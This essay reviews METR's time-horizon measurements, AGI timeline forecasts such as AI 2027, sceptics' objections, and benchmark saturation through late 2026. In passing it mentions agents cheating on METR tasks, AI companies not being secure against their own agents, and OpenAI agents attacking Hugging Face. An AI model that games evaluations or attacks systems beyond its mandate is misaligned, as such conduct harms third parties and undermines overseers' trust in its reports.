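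The table shows what happens if the true horizon in May was four times shorter or four times longer than 16 hours.

| Horizon in May 2026 | Work-month, doubling every 3.6 months | Work-month, doubling every 7 months | Work-year, doubling every 3.6 months | Work-year, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 19 months | 38 months | 32 months | 63 months |
| 16 hours | 12 months | 24 months | 25 months | 49 months |
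| 64 hours | 5 months | 10 months | 18 months | 35 months |

A fourfold change in the starting point is two doublings, so it moves every date by only about 7 months at the faster rate and 14 at the slower. This is why people who expect human-level agents soon aren't much troubled by METR's wide confidence intervals. But an error in the doubling time matters more as the target gets further away, and for the work-year, the two rates give dates two years apart.

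However, errors larger than a factor of four are possible. Depending on how METR treated cheating, its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270, and the highest is already longer than a work-month. Redwood's easily verified tasks and its company tasks differ by a factor of 40 to 60, which is between five and six doublings, or about 20 months even at the faster rate. Two people who agree on the trend can therefore disagree by a year and a half or more about the date if one starts from the Bun port and the other from ordinary work at an AI company.

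The choice of target success rate is also a matter of judgement, and these dates assume 50%. The agent in the earlier worked example had a 50% horizon of 12 hours but an 80% horizon of an hour and a half, so requiring 80% success would add three doublings, or 11 to 21 months, to the dates.

The AI Futures Project ran into this problem when forecasting an "automated coder". It defines this as AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cut the 80% horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one. At a doubling time of four months, that change alone moves the forecast date about six months earlier, without any improvement in agents.

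### Whether growth has to speed up

Some forecasters conclude that the line on METR's chart must eventually bend upwards, an argument that METR's 2025 paper discusses. People can carry on with a project for as long as it takes, so an AGI that can do whatever people can do would have an infinite horizon, meaning no task length at which its success rate dropped below half. A straight line on the chart represents exponential growth, which gives only a finite horizon on any date. If AGI arrives at all, growth must therefore have been faster than exponential at some point.

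When each doubling takes less time than the one before, growth can reach infinity on a definite date. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take 3.6 ÷ 0.1 = 36 months in total. If each took only 5% less time, the total would be 72 months. Agents would go from 16 hours to a work-year in about 19 months on the first curve and 22 on the second, compared with 25 if every doubling took 3.6 months. With data as noisy as METR's, it would be hard to tell which curve agents were on, even though the first reaches infinity three years before the second.

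The AI Futures Project has run into the same difficulty. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) says that people strongly disagree about how far growth should outpace an exponential, which can lead to vastly different forecasts. The project also doubts that any finite time horizon would be enough for an automated coder.

One reply is that the time a task takes people means little for tasks most people fail at, such as proving Fermat's Last Theorem. If an agent that succeeded at half of such tasks would already be past human level, some finite horizon is enough for AGI, and the trend line doesn't have to steepen to reach it. Redefining the horizon to compare agents with people's actual success rates would make it infinite once agents matched people at every task length. But that would be a result of the definition, and the systems might be improving no faster than before.

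The argument is also easy to misuse. Someone who thought a one-year horizon was enough for AGI, and then became convinced that AGI needs an unlimited one, should forecast AGI later, because the target is further away than they thought. To forecast it earlier, they would need a separate reason to think that agents will improve faster.

Cotra argues in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) that long projects are easier to divide than short ones. Several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, because each action depends on the result of the last. A browser game that takes a day to build is a little easier to split, but whoever writes the rules keeps needing to know how the graphics work. For a month-long project, a team can write a design document and hand out the parts, and a project that takes years of labour nearly always needs a team. If agents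 could consistently do 80-hour tasks, manager agents might divide a project of any size and give the pieces to other agents. The horizon, measured in one person's working time, would then rise sharply without any agent getting much better at long tasks.

Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because people working on a project benefit from understanding the whole project in ways their task lists don't capture. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs that understanding might itself be a two-month task. But she thinks the approach might work surprisingly well for many software projects, because agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more thorough records than human teams do.

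If Cotra is right that most year-long software projects are largely bundles of shorter tasks, METR's chart becomes harder to interpret, because METR doesn't count a task as long if people could do the pieces separately. There may then be few true year-long tasks to test agents on, and little need for agents that can do them.

### Other kinds of work

The evidence so far covers only software. In July 2025, METR found similar exponential trends in the other fields it studied, but at very different levels, with screen use the furthest behind.

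Supporters of the argument can treat a gap between fields as a delay. Horizons for screen use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, a gap of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, screen use would reach any given task length 19 to 24 months after software did. If they doubled every seven months, the delay would be 37 to 46 months. This answers the objection that agents are good only at code, provided that the slower fields keep pace. It doesn't apply to work that nobody has managed to turn into a scored test, because that work has no trend to extend.

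### Cotra's forecast

On 14 January 2026 Cotra predicted the longest time horizon METR would have measured for any model by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 then had the longest, at about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Growth might recently have sped up, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40.

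She withdrew the forecast within weeks, after METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at around 12 hours. She didn't take that number literally, given its confidence interval. She was more impressed that the model had solved 14 of the suite's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. She wrote that it was no longer very plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months. Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours.

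Her correction has proved more accurate than her original forecast. If the best horizon started at 12 hours in February and doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach about 80 hours in December, short of 100 but double her earlier 80th percentile. She had given too much weight to the long-run rate and too little to the recent one, and that choice matters most in the arithmetic above. She also returned to a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. She considered this much more likely within three or five years, but wrote that for the first time she saw no solid trend that ruled it out for the current year.

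### AI 2027 and its grading

The best-known forecast of this kind, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a month-by-month story in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates first coding and then AI research. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland said that a detailed story is less likely to turn out true than a vague one, but gives people specific hypotheses to examine.

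The detail also lets the forecasters check their predictions against events. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

The measures behind this average vary widely. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that an earlier grade of 65% rested mainly on measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. Uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up software research, drives the whole scenario but stood at only 17% of the prediction. The forecasters attribute part of the shortfall to having since lowered their estimate of uplift at the scenario's start. AI companies' revenue stood at 80% in that grading and has since overtaken the prediction. Naam adds that the length of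 real work tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than in the scenario.

Some of the predictions about politics and security were wrong. The scenario had China merging its AI projects by mid-2026, and the AI Futures Project says it would probably have heard if that had happened. In the scenario, OpenBrain can defend itself against insider threats by then, but the forecasters don't think Anthropic or OpenAI is yet secure against its own agents. Their biggest error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI, according to the survey they had chosen to measure it.

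### The forecasts of November 2026

By August the AI Futures Project had largely moved away from time horizons and gave most weight to a calculation based on coding uplift, which its staff thought was easier to connect to the automated coder. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI made engineers at AI companies twice as fast, that an automated coder would make them about 20 times as fast, and that the gain over working without AI doubled every five months. The gain is the uplift minus one, so it has to rise from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which would put the automated coder in spring 2028.

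The calculation is simple, but nobody knows the present uplift very well. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff estimated it at 4x on average, while a METR study found 1.04x to 1.2x. METR thought its figure was too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Assuming a present uplift of 1.04x instead of 2x would push back the predicted arrival of the automated coder by nearly two years.

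On 5 November, METR published a report estimating that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. By that measure, the world was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

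The post forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, which is roughly the point at which a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. All the forecasters now expect it in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median was around 2030. The forecasters now also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Lifland and colleagues used several methods to reach their dates.

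| What the method extends | When it predicts a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Recent rate of progress, expressed as skill at choosing research ideas | July or September 2027 |
| Workers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Uplift gained per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
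| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving itself | some time in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Project's full model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

None of these methods extrapolates METR's time horizon. The forecasters who did most to popularise that extrapolation now argue mainly from the speed of research inside AI companies. The methods' results agree fairly well, but at least three of the methods depend on METR's estimate for Anthropic or on Anthropic's own data, so errors in those figures would make all of those methods wrong. In August, Kokotajlo felt somewhat more confident because three methods gave him nearly the same date for the automated coder. Even under his version of the model, the acceleration METR reported in November had less than a 4% chance of happening.

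Like Cotra in January, other forecasters had been too cautious. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

*AI 2027* could be running ahead of reality in August and behind it in November because the two comparisons measure different things. The August grade averaged many predictions about the world, whereas the November one concerns a single quantity at a single company. As Mother Jones reports, Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's report, and OpenAI found only a small increase on a similar measure of its own progress. The three-year shift in Lifland's median is large for a change that rests largely on an estimate few people can check.

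Zvi thinks the forecasters moved in the right direction but perhaps too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks people should have changed their minds months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing their internal pace.

The November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. OpenAI had already paused some of its reinforcement learning after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and Lifland and colleagues themselves call for an industry-wide pause. If companies or governments do slow development, 2027 could end without a superhuman AI researcher and the forecast would still be untested.

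## The case that the trend shows much less

Many people who accept METR's measurements still don't expect human-level agents in the next few years. Some think human time is a poor measure of how hard a task is for an AI. Others think language models lack abilities that people rely on at work, and that doing better on METR's tasks won't give them those abilities. Still others expect even very capable agents to change the economy slowly, because companies, customers and regulators have to change too.

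People often treat these objections as one, but they lead to different forecasts. If human time is the wrong measure, human-level AI could be two years away or forty, and no one can tell which from METR's chart. If the models lack something essential, progress should slow. If the main limit is how quickly people adopt AI, scores could keep rising for years while most offices change little.

### The missing ten-minute AGI

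Soon after METR's first paper, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, published *Where's my ten-minute AGI?* and asked why people were still writing their own emails. The best agents then had a time horizon of about an hour, and most emails take far less time than that to write.

One argument is that a time horizon applies only to the kind of task used to measure it. Tamay Besiroglu, whom Epoch cites, pointed out that computers of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days if measured on chess. Epoch concedes that his conversion of chess ratings into time was speculative. Still, some researchers once thought that solving chess would bring them close to AGI, and Epoch wonders whether people are now making the same mistake with software. Horizons can also be much shorter than METR's. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, people succeeded about 73% of the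 time and took a median of 112 seconds, while the best systems of the time scored a little over 40%. However, Epoch expected agents to have nearly mastered OSWorld by the end of that year.

The one-hour horizon shrinks further if agents must be more reliable. On METR's curve for these agents, raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% cut the horizon to 15 minutes. That change quadruples the required odds of success, and the horizon fell by about the same factor. If the same relationship held at 99% success, where the odds are 99 to 1, the horizon would be well under a minute. Epoch calls this a naive extrapolation, and METR has too little data to measure success rates that high.

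Epoch's remaining answer is that agents lack information they need for the work, which would be true even of an agent that never made a mistake. The essay looks at emails its author received over the past year and what a model would have needed to know to answer them. One was about a possible job, and the model would have needed to know whether he wanted it and when he was free. Another depended on what he and a colleague had said in an earlier conversation. Giving a model access to a calendar is easy, but recording everything people say at work is a much bigger change, with obvious privacy problems. A better model wouldn't remove this obstacle, though a company might by reorganising its records.

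METR doesn't dispute much of this, and expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Epoch accepts that agents are improving exponentially on the kinds of tasks in software benchmarks. Those who trust the trend can therefore treat each of these handicaps as a delay, just as they treat the gap for screen use.

Steve Newman's *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, published in Second Thoughts, estimates the delay. METR had asked contractors to repeat jobs that its own engineers had done in their ordinary work, and the contractors, who lacked the engineers' context, took 5 to 18 times as long. Newman allowed a factor of ten for the missing context and five for requiring 80% success. These multiply to 50, or 5.6 doublings, which would take 40 months at one doubling every seven months, or 20 months at the 3.6-month doubling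 time of METR's newest suite.

Newman expected messier work and other fields to add more years, and thought AI that is fully human-level across a broad range of tasks was at least ten years away. He had also planned to write that the trend nearly ruled out AGI within five years, but dropped that claim when OpenAI's o3's result was above the trend line.

METR tried to check whether messiness matters by giving each task a point for each of 16 features that might make real work harder for an AI, such as a changing environment or a result that a computer can't score. Agents did worse on the messier tasks but improved at about the same rate as on the tidier ones. This mildly supports the view that messiness only delays progress, but all the tasks were fairly tidy. They averaged only 3.2 points and none scored above 8, whereas METR thought that writing a good research paper would score between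 9 and 15.

### When longer tasks aren't harder

All these delay calculations assume that longer tasks are harder. Some critics deny that the time a task takes a person is a general measure of its difficulty. Persuading two relatives to speak to each other again and typing a thousand receipts into a spreadsheet might each take a weekend, but practice at one doesn't help with the other. Similarly, physicists aren't considered great because they can manage longer tasks than their colleagues. The same critics point out that a benchmark needs a test of success that can be written in advance, but in much research, working out what would count as a solution is part of the problem.

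A measure can predict well without explaining anything, though. Developers can forecast quite accurately how a language model's errors in predicting text will fall as they train it with more computing power. Lower error has accompanied better performance on a huge range of tasks, although nobody has derived that relationship from first principles. Time horizons might also predict performance without explaining it, but they have a shorter record.

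The best evidence for the critics comes from freelance work. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real commissioned projects, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis, and human evaluators judge whether a paying client would accept the results. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* compared agents' success rates with the time each project had taken a professional. Success rates did not fall on projects that had taken longer, and if anything rose slightly. Agents can't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. The Center decided not to report time horizons.

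This result rests on few successes. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the index has 240 projects, so the best agent, with a pass rate of 15.8%, succeeded on fewer than 40. Sorting those by length leaves only a handful in each group. The projects also come from many fields, such as animation and programming. Longer projects could be harder within each field, yet show no such pattern overall if agents are better in the fields with longer projects. The Center accepts that length predicts difficulty in coding. Its finding counts heavily against a single time horizon for all remote work, but much less against METR's trend for software.

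The exponential trends that METR found in other fields support the critics in one respect, because some of them are slow. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reported that horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and competitive programming were doubling every two to six months, while those for Tesla's self-driving software were doubling about every 20 months. Over five years, doubling every 20 months multiplies the horizon by 8, while doubling every seven months multiplies it by about 380. A field with such slow growth falls further behind software tasks each year, rather than following them after a fixed delay.

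### Abilities that models may lack

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, doesn't think language models will lead to human-level intelligence. He thinks a system has to learn how the physical world works, and that it won't learn this from text alone. METR's chart can't show whether he is right, because agents could master every software task on it and still not understand the physical world.

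Others think language models could reach human-level performance, but not soon. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was a decade away, and called the remaining problems tractable but difficult. A month later another OpenAI co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, told Patel that models "just generalize dramatically worse than people".

Patel had set out his own view in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours building small tools to help produce his show and found it hard to get humanlike work out of language models. He thought the main problem was that they don't learn on the job. A new human assistant may be no better than a model on the first day, but after six months of corrections they know what the boss likes and which mistakes to avoid.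 Patel forecast that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as people do.

In December 2025, laboratories were paying for environments that train models in particular skills, such as navigating a website or building a financial model in Excel. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel argued that either models will soon learn such skills for themselves, which would make this training pointless, or they won't, in which case AGI isn't imminent. He said that some laboratory would probably release something called continual learning in 2026, but that reaching human level might take another five to ten years, so such a release would not prove him wrong.

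Karpathy's decade runs to 2035 and Patel's date is 2032, so neither forecast can be judged yet. However, events in 2026 cast some doubt on Patel's either/or. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that during the AI-driven acceleration METR found at Anthropic, the company's researchers still used their models mainly as assistants, and fully autonomous contributions played a small part. If that is right, models that don't learn on the job can still speed up the research that might teach them to. They could then gain that ability well before 2032, even if Patel is right about its importance.

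METR's estimate has its own weaknesses. It rests on an index of tasks that are easy to verify, which METR says could exaggerate the real improvement, and the pace from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident about this, and its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation.

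A forum post, *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, makes the stronger claim that language models have made no progress on any of six basic problems, including continual learning, generalisation and reliability. This is too strong, at least for reliability. METR's 80% horizon rose from about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 3 hours and 6 minutes for the early version of Claude Mythos Preview, although this shows a gain only on METR's tasks.

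### Marcus's forecast

In May 2026, when METR's result for Mythos caused widespread alarm online, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a forecast that could be checked within months, which few sceptics have done. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objected that succeeding half the time is a low bar and that nobody had data for success rates of 95% or 99%. He suspected that much of the recent gain came from tools around the model, such as programs that run code and verify results. Such tools would help most in coding and mathematics, and might help little elsewhere.

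He also accused people alarmed by the trend of a "trillion pound baby" fallacy. A baby may double its weight in four months, but it won't keep doubling at that rate into adulthood. This is a good argument against extending METR's line forever. But it doesn't establish when growth will stop, and forecasts over short periods can be right even if growth doesn't last very long.

Marcus forecast that Mythos would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety's update did not include Mythos, but it included two other Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%. Every model in the update scored under 20%, though Fable 5 was above the more tentative 10% figure that Marcus gave for Mythos.

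He judged the level of performance well, but the speed of improvement is harder to fit with his argument. The best score was 2.5% when the index launched, and it rose sixfold in less than a year. Most of the work is neither coding nor mathematics, and people have to grade it, which suggests that the gains reach beyond the fields where software can check the answer. However, Fable 5 failed on more than four projects in five, and the Center judged none of the three displayed examples of its work fit to hand to a client.

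Marcus has a more basic complaint about the word AGI. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that people who say AGI has already arrived are confusing high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with the real-world flexibility that used to define the term.

### From ability to impact

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor can accept nearly everything in the previous section and still expect slow change. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* separates progress in AI methods from the work of building useful products, and both from adoption. Factories had electric motors for decades before they gained much from them, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work to suit the motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar delay with AI. They also expect companies to keep people in charge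 where mistakes are serious, even when agents score well, because somebody has to answer for those mistakes.

Company behaviour in 2026 partly fits this. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!, May 2026) argued that a new record on METR's chart wouldn't by itself persuade American companies to hand work over to AI. The Stanford economist Nick Bloom and his colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives, and most reported little measurable impact from AI. Bloom described the results in a press release from the freelance marketplace Upwork (2026), which he advises.

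However, AI agents may already be affecting hiring. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) measured American companies' exposure to agents by how closely their share prices moved with weekly agent use, and compared this with 34.8 million job postings. Companies one standard deviation more exposed had 2.1% lower growth in postings over the next six months and 3.2% lower over nine. The difference was concentrated in non-senior jobs and was not statistically significant for senior ones. Once Tsyvinski accounted for exposure to agents, exposure to AI in general did not help predict growth in postings.

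These effects on advertised jobs are small and don't show that agents replaced anybody. Share prices reflect what investors expect, and the exposed companies may differ in other ways that affect hiring. But the effects appear with agents and not with AI use in general, as one would expect if employers care whether AI can carry out a whole task.

Patel disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about why adoption has been slow. He thinks the models can't do the work yet, and he denies that large companies are holding back because their managers are stodgy. Both explanations fit the same disappointing surveys, but they imply different responses to a much better agent. Narayanan and Kapoor would still expect years of reorganisation, while Patel would expect companies to start using it fairly quickly, as they would hire a good new employee.

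Zvi Mowshowitz replied to Patel in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that change will be very uneven and then sudden in places. He wrote that once the technology is ready and he works out how to get AI to do a job, the job is done for good. This is more true of a single writer with nobody to consult than of a hospital. It may also be true of an AI company, which can hand research to its own agents without persuading a customer or a regulator.

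### The slow forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AGI in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050. The experts' dates for a 25% and a 75% chance were 2039 and 2065. Superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction, gave a median date of 2047.

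People often quote 2050 without mentioning that the forecast assumes AGI arrives this century. Dropping that assumption pushes the date back. With an 80% chance that AGI arrives this century, the overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, somewhere in the later 2050s. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate questions. The institute's demanding definition of AGI also pushes the date back.

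The same panel has been too cautious about benchmarks. Forecasting Research Institute asked how long the best 80% horizon on METR's chart would be at the end of 2026. The best was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos. The median expert also predicted that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours in 2030, while the superforecasters said 2028. Eight hours is only 1.4 doublings from Mythos's figure, which would take about five months at the recent rate or ten at the original one.

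The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that its experts were substantially underestimating progress. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader noted that 33% was five of 15 problems, and that earlier models had solved three of the 15 between them. That makes the error look less dramatic, but the institute had found the same bias on three older benchmarks.

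Someone can misjudge how fast scores will rise and still be right that AI will take decades to do the work of every desk profession, so the record of past forecasts doesn't show that 2050 is too late by the same margin. It does weaken one argument for a late date, that progress on the tests will soon slow.

Forecasters' opinions have also shifted in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* tracks public forecasts of when AGI will arrive. It found that nearly everyone who changed their forecast during 2025 moved it later, while everyone who did so between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

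### Where the two sides part

Both sides accept that agents have improved very fast on software tasks that a computer can check. They disagree about these points:

- **Slowing down.** The optimists about speed need only a few more doublings. Marcus expects growth to run into limits but hasn't said at what length of task.
- **Learning on the job.** Patel thinks an agent needs it to do a person's work. The companies' plans assume that, for research at least, notes, summaries and human direction can do much of the same job.
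- **Checking the work.** A 50% success rate is very useful if a test can reject the failures cheaply. If checking takes an expert as long as doing the task, the agent has saved nobody any time.
- **Carrying over.** If training on code also improves architecture and animation, the Remote Labor Index should keep climbing. If not, it should stall while METR's horizons lengthen.
- **AI research itself.** Narayanan and Kapoor's obstacles are weakest inside AI companies. If agents can speed up research there, slow adoption everywhere else won't hold back the models. The forecasts for 2027 depend on this more than on anything else.

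The writer Richard Hanania observes that people who see AI as a normal technology prefer market indicators, while those who expect boundless prosperity or disaster listen to people in the industry. Records of what agents finish inside companies, such as the OpenAI data that Naam uses, could persuade both groups. Naam complains that Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration, hasn't published comparable records.

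## Whether scores are levelling off from one model to the next

Time horizons can't keep doubling forever, but the forecasts for 2027 require only a few more doublings. Those forecasts therefore depend on whether the gains from one model to the next have already begun to shrink. This is hard to tell, because growth that will soon level off looks much like sustained growth at first, and scores on a test flatten once it has no hard problems left, even if the models keep improving.

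### How near a ceiling could be without showing

The usual model of growth with a limit is the logistic curve, which starts out exponential and then flattens towards a ceiling. METR uses the same formula for another purpose, to relate success to task length. If L is the ceiling and x is the value that pure exponential growth would have reached by some date, the actual value y is:

y = x(1 − y/L)

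At a tenth of its ceiling, a quantity is only 10% below the exponential. Halfway to the ceiling, it is 50% below.

METR's measurements are much too rough to detect a 10% shortfall from exponential growth and can barely detect a 50% one. METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. If exponential growth would have brought the horizon to exactly 16 hours, growth that levels off towards a ceiling of 18 hours would have brought it to 8.5 hours, which is the lower end of the interval.

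The table treats METR's estimates for three models as the exponential path and continues it for two more doublings.

| Model | Horizon with no ceiling | With a ceiling of 18 hours | With a ceiling of 100 hours | METR's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 h | 4.1 h | 5.1 h | 2.8–12 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | 7.2 h | 10.7 h | 5–66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 16 h | 8.5 h | 13.8 h | 8.5–55 h |
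| One doubling later | 32 h | 11.5 h | 24 h | |
| Two doublings later | 64 h | 14 h | 39 h | |

METR's results up to May 2026 did not rule out a ceiling barely above the latest estimate. For the ceiling to be that low, METR would have had to overestimate all three models. This is unlikely, but less so than it sounds, because the three estimates depend on the same few dozen long tasks. The ceiling would be obvious after the time needed for two more doublings, about seven months at the recent rate, because exponential growth would then predict 64 hours and the ceiling would allow only 14.

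A ceiling also lengthens the doubling time. When the horizon reaches a fifth of the ceiling, it grows at four-fifths of its original rate, so a doubling time of 131 days becomes 164 days. METR's two older task suites show about the same difference, with doubling times of 165 and 131 days for models since 2023. A change of tasks could therefore hide a ceiling at five times the current horizon, or make one appear where there is none.

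METR doesn't fit an S-curve to the data because data with no slowdown don't show where the curve's ceiling is. S-curves with ceilings of 18 hours and 100 hours both fit all three intervals in the table.

The November update raised the lowest ceiling the data allow. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that means a horizon of 40 hours, with an interval proportionally as wide as the one for Mythos, the interval would start at about 21 hours. That would rule out an 18-hour ceiling and make the lowest possible ceiling about 45 hours. New results can raise that figure, but they can't show that there is no ceiling.

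### When the test has the ceiling

Flat scores often come from faults in the test. Timothy B. Lee traces scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from history to genetics that researchers published in 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9% that year. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. On a chart, the shrinking gains look like a technology reaching its limits.

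About 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors, so an honest test-taker can't score much above 93%. GPT-4 scored about 7 points below that limit and GPT-4.1 about 3 points below it, so a gain of less than 4 points closed more than half of the remaining gap. Companies then stopped reporting MMLU scores.

Faulty tests limit how high agents can score on SWE-bench Verified, which asks them to fix real bugs in published software. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of its problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit covered 27.6% of the benchmark, so at least 16% of all its problems are faulty. If their tests reject every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which can raise scores for reasons unrelated to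 skill. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability, and in September Epoch AI rated it "Flawed".

Flattening scores on SWE-bench Verified would therefore be weak evidence about the agents' abilities, as would rising scores once they exceed the maximum that correct work can earn.

When scores on a test are already close to the maximum, newer models can still improve by reaching them at a lower cost. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, at $0.52 per task in February 2026. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.5% at $0.17 per task, about a third of the cost.

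### Results on harder tests

The tests below replaced older ones that had become too easy, or were built to last longer.

| Test | Best scores | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) | Nearly saturated |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 0.5% (March 2026), 30.2% (July), 62.7% (September), 70.3% (November) | Below people, who solve 100%; still rising |
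| ARC-AGI-3, provider adapter harness | 99.9% (September 2026), 100% (November) | Saturated |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025), 97.6% on a corrected set (September 2026) | Saturated; no comparable human score |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 13.4% (early 2025), 44.7% (April 2026) | Rising at the last date shown; no comparable human score |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 56.3% (Claude Fable 5.1), 69.9% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) | Rising |

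The ARC Prize Foundation designs its ARC-AGI tests to be easy for people and hard for AI. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver works out the rule behind each puzzle from a few examples. ARC-AGI-3 puts an agent in small game-like environments, where it must find out how they work. People solve all of these environments, but the best model when the foundation released the test in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

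Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, both less than six months after release. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in November, according to the foundation's results as reproduced in Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi.

GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day in a different harness. The foundation compares models using the standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike. The provider adapter harness lets the agent use OpenAI's features for managing what stays in the model's context. An agent exploring an unfamiliar game soon builds up a long record of what it has tried, and if the software drops the wrong part, the agent may have to rediscover a rule. GPT-6.2 Astra's run cost $24,200 in the standard harness and $4,100 with the adapter, where it scored 100%. The higher cost in the standard harness also suggests that the agent repeated work there.

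The 100% score is the right figure for judging whether an AI system can match people on these games, because a customer can buy the model and harness together. Comparing one model with the next requires the standard figures, since the adapter score can't rise any further.

The closest thing to a slowdown in the table is in the standard figures, where the best score rose by 32.5 points in the six weeks before 3 September but by only 7.6 in the eleven weeks after it. Saturation doesn't explain the difference, because there was still plenty of room to improve. But the smaller gain is a single step between two models from one company, and the newer model's perfect score in the other harness suggests that the remaining failures have more to do with memory than with working out the rules.

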